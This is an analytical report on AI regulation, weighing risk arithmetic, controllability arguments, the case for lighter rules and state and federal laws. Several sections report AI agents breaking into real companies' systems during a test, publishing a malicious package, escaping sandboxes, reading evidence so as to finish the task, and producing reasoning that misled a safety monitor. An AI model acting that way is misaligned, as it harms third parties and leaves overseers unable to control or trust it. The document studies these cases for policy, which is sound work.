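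Still, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never have solved a hard sudoku can verify a finished one in a minute or two. Superhuman ability is a bigger problem in work like research planning or business strategy, where a bad answer can look good for years. Researchers are also trying to use some AI systems to oversee others, but nobody knows how well this will work on systems far above human ability.

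### Many systems and rare failures

A very small chance of failure can still be too large if there are enough systems. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that N systems each have a probability q of failing badly in a given year, and that one failure makes no other more or less likely. Each system gets through the year with probability 1 − q, and all of them do with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

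1 − (1 − q)^N

If 1,000 systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year (q = 0.001), the chance that at least one fails that year is about 63%, even though any single system would fail only once in a thousand years on average. Keeping that chance down to 1% requires q to be about 0.00001, so each system must be 100 times less likely to fail. With ten times as many systems, q would have to be about ten times lower again.

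Whether 63% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. A failure that wastes someone's afternoon doesn't call for regulation, but if a failure could kill millions of people, even a 1% chance per year is far too high, because it means a chance of about 39% over 50 years. The simplest reason to hold more capable systems to a stricter standard is that each failure may do more harm even if the failure rate stays the same.

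Testing can't easily establish that a system meets such a standard. At q = 0.00001, 1,000 systems would have to run for a century before we should expect one failure. A clean record over a few months would therefore be almost worthless as evidence, so a regulator who wanted that level of assurance would need some understanding of why the systems are safe.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights and therefore the same faults. The table compares three possibilities for 1,000 systems, each with the same yearly failure probability of about 0.001. In the middle row, half of that probability comes from a shared fault that makes every copy fail at once.

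| Source of failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Average failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 63% | Practically zero | 1 |
| Half independent, half shared | 39% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| Shared faults only | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

Shared faults make a year without any failure more likely, but they also make it possible for everything to fail together. If the faults were independent, the odds of ten or more failures in the same year would be about one in nine million. A society that can cope with a software failure at one hospital may not cope with failures at a thousand hospitals on the same morning. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, shared faults reduce the danger in this example, because only the chance of at least one failure matters.

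Shared faults weaken safeguards. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would both miss only one in 10,000. If they were copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they would both miss one in 100.

Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence about correlated failures among AI agents. In the Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company, although this sample is biased because investigators were looking for attacks. Another model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. Identical copies can therefore behave differently even in nearly identical situations.

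### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his paper, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a hypothetical world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never make one, but out of billions, a few would, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity or for extortion, and they would be enough to destroy many cities.

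Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, the world has no reliable way to solve high-stakes problems between states, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

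Bostrom considers other dangers besides easy destruction. A technology might give powerful states strong incentives to strike first, or encourage millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to ruin, as in a much worse version of global warming. It might also carry a hidden risk that even careful and cooperative people would miss. AI could plausibly fit more than one of these descriptions. A model that walks amateurs through making a pathogen would be like an easily made bomb. A race to build superintelligence would be closer to another of his examples, in which the physicists of the Manhattan Project find a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted all of humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

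Bostrom thinks only two remedies are general enough: policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance that can make states cooperate. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and AI checks the feed for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. It would also take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so waiting for a warning shot before starting could leave too little time.

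Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't weigh most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is. He implicitly believed this for most of his life, but he now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever. We can't test either hypothesis by looking at the past, because a civilisation that had discovered such a technology probably wouldn't have survived.

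In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a lottery. New technologies build on earlier ones, so researchers could map in advance where the dangerous ones are likely to be. He also worries that more surveillance could radicalise people. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers so much in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković offers both points as additions to Bostrom's proposals and doesn't claim to refute Bostrom's hypothesis.

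Bostrom's own reasoning weakens the point about radicalisation. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5 to 10%, because in many scenarios a handful would be enough. By the same logic, doubling their number wouldn't raise the risk much.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to control stronger AI strictly, but it is also a reason to avoid the most extreme remedies, because a permanent tyranny would be an irreversible disaster too. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress for good. This risk suggests starting with narrower measures, like those he describes for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that nobody needed their own synthesis machine.

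### Could anyone control a superintelligence?

Bostrom's remedies assume that governments can control a dangerous technology by controlling the people who use it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that this would be enough for a superintelligence. In his paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, even in principle, and that there are good reasons to think it can't. People can't predict every decision of a much smarter system, because they would have to be equally smart to do so. They may also be unable to understand its explanations or prove that it will stay safe as it learns and changes.

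Yampolskiy also thinks that controlling AI involves a dilemma. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally may stop in the middle of a motorway, while one with more discretion waits for a safe place. A car with still more discretion guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A car with the most discretion doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. Literal obedience is dangerous because people give bad orders, but the more a machine uses its own judgment to protect people from their mistakes, the less control they have.

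The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He asks how people could control something they can "neither understand nor predict", and expects superintelligence to be more a second species than a tool. He fears AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but thinks people could keep control of very capable tools that lack at least one of the three.

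Critics of the uncontrollability argument can point out that control doesn't require perfect prediction. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but can still close the program. Engineers can verify programs designed to be verifiable, even though computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. People might similarly be able to design a superintelligence that they could control well enough. Bengio and colleagues mention research on AI that makes predictions without pursuing its own goals, and that could help oversee less trustworthy agents.

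This reply shows that uncontrollability hasn't been proved, but not that control will work. A chess program doesn't try to stop anyone from closing it, and today's neural networks are very far from being designed for verification. So Yampolskiy's argument is best read as a reason to demand evidence of control before anyone builds a superintelligence.

If nobody could control a superintelligence, regulations about how to monitor it or when to shut it down would be useless once it existed. Governments could still control the companies and computers needed to build it. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore want a ban on building superintelligence, at least until there is a convincing way to control it, and should not be satisfied with a licence to operate one.

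### What experts agree and disagree about

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, according to Bengio and colleagues. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experts differ over what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how much access people will give them. Those who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies and remain as manageable are sceptical on all three points.

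There was more agreement about the models of early 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control under their strict definition. Models had shown some relevant abilities in laboratories, such as disabling simulated oversight and then making false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require them to combine many abilities over a long time and outside the laboratory.

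Bengio and colleagues say that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation, which is a reason for regulators to act early. But they also say it is hard to determine how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified, or to tell when a model has reached that point. This makes it hard for regulators to know what to require.

### What Anthropic's incidents add

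The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September are some of the best evidence about how current models behave when real safeguards fail. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

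Mythos 5 behaved worst. It needed an email address to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

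Mythos 5 kept writing throughout that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks this was a mistake. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task.

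Its written reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, based on another Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. This is direct evidence for the worry about checking, and it is more striking because the model probably wasn't trying to fool anyone.

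However, the incidents don't show an AI system trying to escape human control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what the models had done. OpenAI's agents did coordinate in the Hugging Face break-in. Other safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products would have blocked its models' attacks, and so would isolating the test from the internet. Anthropic is judging its own models and has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation.

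### Do today's failures predict tomorrow's?

Newer models aren't necessarily more reckless, and training can make a large difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In separate tests on ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

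But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how Mythos 5 would behave either, because none had combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. A regulator who relied on the new scores could likewise miss harmful behavior in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

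Successful oversight of current models is limited evidence that oversight will work on future ones. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing techniques largely work well but depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text and having limited ability to game tests. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, a monitor that works because the model is bad at deceiving it may fail on a model that is good at deception.

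Today's failures won't necessarily carry over to stronger models either. Some are partly failures of competence, and a stronger model would presumably be better at recognising when it is on the real internet. The effect on safety would depend on how it used that knowledge. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but went ahead because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A stronger model with the same respect for authorisation might be safer than Opus 4.7, but one that pursued only the task would be more dangerous because it understood its situation better.

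Predictions about capability can also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents couldn't yet sustain the long autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. The runs in Anthropic's summer incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Those models were still nowhere near able to evade people permanently, but they kept going long enough that no one should still count on a model losing track of what it is doing as a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues also concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. That is still uncertain after the summer's incidents, although they make the danger easier to imagine.

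## What is the case for lighter rules?

Most serious advocates of lighter rules accept that AI can do harm, but they doubt that restricting AI is a good way to prevent that harm, and they expect restrictions to create new problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this position in the most detail. They published it in April 2025 and revised parts of it after the break-ins of 2026.

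### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect the largest effects to take decades and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

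Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the number of steps between a new capability and its effects. A laboratory develops a method, companies build products with it, people try the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work, sometimes after a change in the law. A better model doesn't remove the obstacles to the later steps. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. An AI capable of running a power grid has no control over one until somebody connects it. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), sums up the idea.

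The guide cites figures from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that adoption is slow. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

The first figure also shows that an obstacle to adoption can disappear quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that chose a model automatically, because users didn't have to learn anything. Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that require adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself. An AI company can also use its newest model in its own research without waiting for other organisations to change.

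*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes their inference that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing AI down could weaken a country's defences while its adversaries kept improving their attacks.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, disagrees more fundamentally. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If nobody slows down, he gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical debater in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026),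 is less alarmed, but still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to reject these forecasts, but they describe their own prediction as the median outcome and accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, particularly if AI learns to improve itself. Safety rules have to cover more than the median outcome, just as cities have fire codes even though most houses never burn down.

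### Resilience instead of restriction

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan turned to policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) whether AI was normal. By their account, he thought its abilities surprised even its developers and that this justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies could sell. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, the more it does the following:

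1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but that hasn't happened.
2. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Advocates of lighter rules mainly oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and governments could enforce it partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to restrict a capability would therefore need more and more power, first over releases, then over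 downloadable models and perhaps over where researchers could travel.

Supporters of lighter rules also point to the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But this precedent is less reassuring for AI, because AI's worst failures might be permanent, while officials in the 1990s feared that criminals would communicate in secret, which the country could survive.

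AI also has a partial equivalent of uranium, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that essentially one company, Nvidia, designs the most advanced ones and another, TSMC, makes them. Limits on chips would most affect whoever builds a dangerous system first, since imitators can often manage with fewer. A delay of a few months is also useful. If every new hacking model reached attackers six months after it reached defenders, the defenders would have a head start each time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders can help, but they doubt that restriction can achieve much more.

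Instead, they want governments to invest in resilience, a system's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. In computer security, this includes paying people who report flaws, fixing software faster, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. In biology, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

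Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is a type of program that automatically searches other software for flaws. Such programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited greatly, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is fair for finding flaws, but AI agents now do more than that. With older tools, a person has to do the rest once a flaw is found, whereas Claude Mythos 5 carried out a whole break-in by itself.

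Resilience also works only if people can recover from the first failure. A hospital hit by hackers can restore its records from a backup, but people could not regain control from an AI system that had permanently taken it. So resilience is a much better answer to hackers than to irreversible harm, and the possibility of such harm is one of the main premises of the argument for strict control.

A more practical difficulty is that governments have neglected resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislators to spend money and requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which American government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company. There is therefore a real risk that a government persuaded by only half of their argument would drop the restrictions and never pay for the defences. A government could instead do both, using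 the months of delay from a restriction to repair the most exposed systems.

### How the authors answered the events of 2026

After the summer's break-ins, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a reply, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread deployment. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

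The first admission damages the original thesis most. If risks arise when people deploy AI, regulators can leave development largely alone, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Someone could save the thesis by counting any use of a model as deployment, including testing, but then regulators would have to supervise the laboratories, which is much closer to what supporters of strict control want.

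Their view of control has also shifted. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that control isn't a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They remain cautiously optimistic. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how the companies organise themselves. Citing them in favour of leaving the companies alone therefore relies on an outdated version of their position.

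Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents give their view some support. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if danger grows gradually. This is decent evidence, but an agent that hid its actions well would be missing from the known incidents, so those incidents will tend to make agents look worse at hiding their actions than they are. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts makes it less likely that many similar cases went unnoticed there, but it can't rule them out elsewhere.

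Another argument for lighter rules is that existing law already covers much of the harm, and the investigations that followed support it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents could help OpenAI's defence by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. If they are right, courts may be able to hold a company responsible without any new theory of machine behaviour, although lawsuits mostly come after the harm.

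By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were asking how close AI was to improving itself. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure this, among other things. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because such a result can go out of date within months. They still say that resilience "must become central", though as one of several defences.

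### Costs and the light touch

Complying with rules also costs money, and fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%.

A threshold can remove most of this burden. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that few start-ups could afford to train. But small firms also build on large firms' models, so rules that apply only to large firms can still hurt them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for more than two weeks. An estimate of regulation's effects that counted only paperwork would omit both such losses and any disasters the rules prevented.

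Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework for AI could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of conflicting rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". There are fewer state laws than the number of bills suggests, however. Gomes cites a count in which 42 states introduced AI bills in 2025 but fewer than 10% of the bills became law. A national company can also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as long as the rules don't contradict each other. Still, a single federal law would be easier to follow, and it needn't be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

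In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) noted that some members of the next Congress wanted "heavy-handed" regulation but would have to get it past a president who preferred a light touch. Londono saw a chance for modest legislation that would address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This may be a good forecast of what can pass, but a veto threat isn't evidence of how much control AI needs.

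The Trump administration has said it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and it followed that approach in September's voluntary accord. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, contrast the president's view with that of the Senate majority leader, who said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me". Cooperation lets officials and companies agree in weeks on measures that might take Congress years, and change them as the technology changes. It also draws on the companies, which know their own models best, though a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

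Having no law doesn't guarantee light treatment either. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was extraordinary in all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's senses, because officials acted on attacks they feared, restricted the company that made the tool, and didn't wait for Congress. A licensing law that Congress had debated and passed would have avoided the third problem, and Anthropic might have known in advance what it had to do.

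### Who writes the rules, and who gets the power?

Companies have good reason to influence rules that apply to them, and they often know more about the technology than the officials in charge. A leading AI developer might even welcome an expensive licence if it kept competitors out of the market. People who suspect this see the industry's warnings as self-serving. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) considers the apocalyptic talk of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a form of misdirection. He thinks they speak like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

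A warning can be self-serving and still be true. The leading companies have mostly used their influence to weaken rules. Several of them opposed SB 1047, and the review period in the June executive order shrank in the industry's favour, though Anthropic has also funded supporters of stronger safeguards. Light rules are therefore at least as vulnerable to capture as strict ones, and voluntary agreements that companies negotiate in private may be the most vulnerable. Published standards, and regulators with enough technical staff to disagree with the companies, would help in either case.

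The worry about concentrated power is harder to deal with. If only a few licensed companies could build strong AI, those companies and the agency supervising them might gain enormous power over everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that government will permanently expand its control over what people may build, publish and research. They cite the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an early example.

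However, power over AI is already concentrated without a licensing system. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Light rules would do little to change that. Many people who favour strict control also worry about concentrated power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a view of AI as an increasingly autonomous power, in which concentrated power and loss of control are both main risks.

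The argument also works better against licensing than against a ban. A licence to build superintelligence would give a few organisations a legal monopoly on the most powerful systems. A ban would avoid that, though it would still need inspectors, whose powers a government could abuse.

### Can restricting open models make people less safe?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Supporters of restriction point out that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from such a model. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts this but argues that restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk elsewhere.

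Gomes starts from the shortage of computing power in most of the world. One study he cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those had the chips that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, a government or university that can't train its own model can download one and adapt it. If these downloadable models became unavailable, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules. He also notes that customers can remove safeguards from some closed models when companies let them retrain the models, so limiting downloads would solve only part of the problem.

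His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a case in which American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips. This proves that some people evade controls, but not that the controls made anyone less safe. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those were workplace bans, and a ban on downloading a dangerous model's weights might work quite differently.

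Another problem with the claim that restriction reduces oversight is that it holds only if someone was watching the users before. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can look for misuse and block accounts. Nobody can do this reliably for a model on a private computer, and Gomes acknowledges that running models locally avoids the monitoring that cloud services allow. His argument therefore works better against cutting people off from supervised services than against restricting downloads. Restricting open models could still do other harm, such as taking a useful tool from security researchers or leaving poorer countries dependent on a few suppliers.

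Once thousands of people have copies of a model, a ban mainly burdens those who obey it. Holding back the first model with a new and dangerous ability may do more to prevent harm, because attackers may have no substitute yet.

Gomes's own proposal is strict. He wants AI chips to have tamper-resistant features that record large training runs and prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models. He also thinks governments will probably need an international institution with a role like the nuclear inspectorate's.

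### Would better design answer the objections?

It helps to ask which objections would remain if a strict regime had competent staff, published criteria, a right of appeal and low costs for small firms.

| Objection | Would good design answer it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains power only through deployment, so controlling development is unnecessary | No | None, if the claim is true |
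| Governments can't keep capabilities from spreading | Only partly | Use short delays to prepare defences |
| Rules burden small firms | Mostly | Cover only the most capable models |
| State laws conflict | Yes | One federal standard at least as strong |
| Companies will capture the regulator | Partly | Published standards and independent technical staff |
| Licences concentrate power | Partly | Appeals, expiry dates, or a ban instead of licences |
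| Limits on open models displace users | Partly | Target new dangerous abilities and offer supervised access |

The first objection, if true, would defeat the case for almost any strict regime, and it is mainly a disagreement about how AI will develop. Most of the others are reasons to write better laws. The objections also apply to different laws. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. Someone could therefore oppose licensing frontier models but support a strict law on deepfakes.

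Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that applies however the rules are designed. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI risk because those estimates lack the sort of evidence that insurers use to set prices. Suppose a strict regime would cost $1 trillion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. It would be worth the money if that chance were above 2%, but nobody can show whether it is 1% or 10%. The calculation also leaves out any new dangers the regime would create.

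But a government that chooses light rules is also relying on an estimate, namely that the chance is low. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that reduce the uncertainty or help whether the chance is high or low. They say both camps already support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and in May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. That is a strong case for starting with those measures, but it gives a government much less guidance if a company is about to train a system that the company may not be able to control.

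## What would strict control consist of?

Strict control could range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to banning them from building certain systems. These rules take effect at different stages of a model's development and use, and a rule that applies only at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier.

An imaginary model makes the differences easier to see. A large American company starts training Heron in March and finishes in June. Its engineers then use Heron to write code and help design the next model. In July, tests show that Heron is extremely good at hacking. In August, it escapes from a test environment and gets into another company's server but does no damage. The company plans to put Heron on sale in September.

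### Safety plans and incident reports

The mildest binding rules require companies to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published plans, even though political enthusiasm for regulating AI has cooled since 2023.

Three American states have such laws. California's SB 53, the milder law that followed the veto of SB 1047, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York. The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California.

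The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), but the final law left out that ban.

Under SB 53, Heron's maker must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If the plan promises that only vetted customers will get a model this good at hacking, but the company sells Heron to everyone, California's attorney general can sue. But the company decides what to promise, and if its plan were vaguer, the state couldn't stop Heron from going on sale in September.

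It's less clear whether the company would have to report the August break-in. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with an earlier federal draft. The state definitions of a "critical safety incident" generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The federal draft didn't require harm, but it left out deception. Heron harmed nobody, so its maker could argue that state law, though meant to provide early warning, doesn't require a report unless Heron also deceived its developers.

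SB 53 partly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from such use and regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments. A Californian official could therefore learn in the autumn that engineers had been relying on Heron since June, but would have no power to make them stop.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. These laws probably work mainly by letting journalists, employees and courts hold a company to its plan. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to know that a company has broken its plan.

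### Outside audits

Illinois goes further than the other two states. From 2028, large developers there will need an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can discover that a company skipped the tests it promised or recorded a failure as a success, which nobody can learn from the published plan.

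Yearly audits can come too late. If the auditor visits Heron's maker each December, the company could have used the model for six months and sold it for three before anyone from outside looks at the records. An audit may improve how the company treats its next model, but it can't keep Heron off the market.

Financial auditing also gives reasons for caution about AI audits. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI auditor who depends on a few very large customers would face a similar temptation. An AI auditor may also lack the kind of detailed standards that accountants apply, and have little to check a company against except the company's own plan.

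More frequent access would help with the timing. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal from December to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor on site in July could read Heron's hacking results that week.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that contain most of the stricter options. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Under each proposal, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous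 models.

A dash in the table marks a point on which their comparison gives no detail.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
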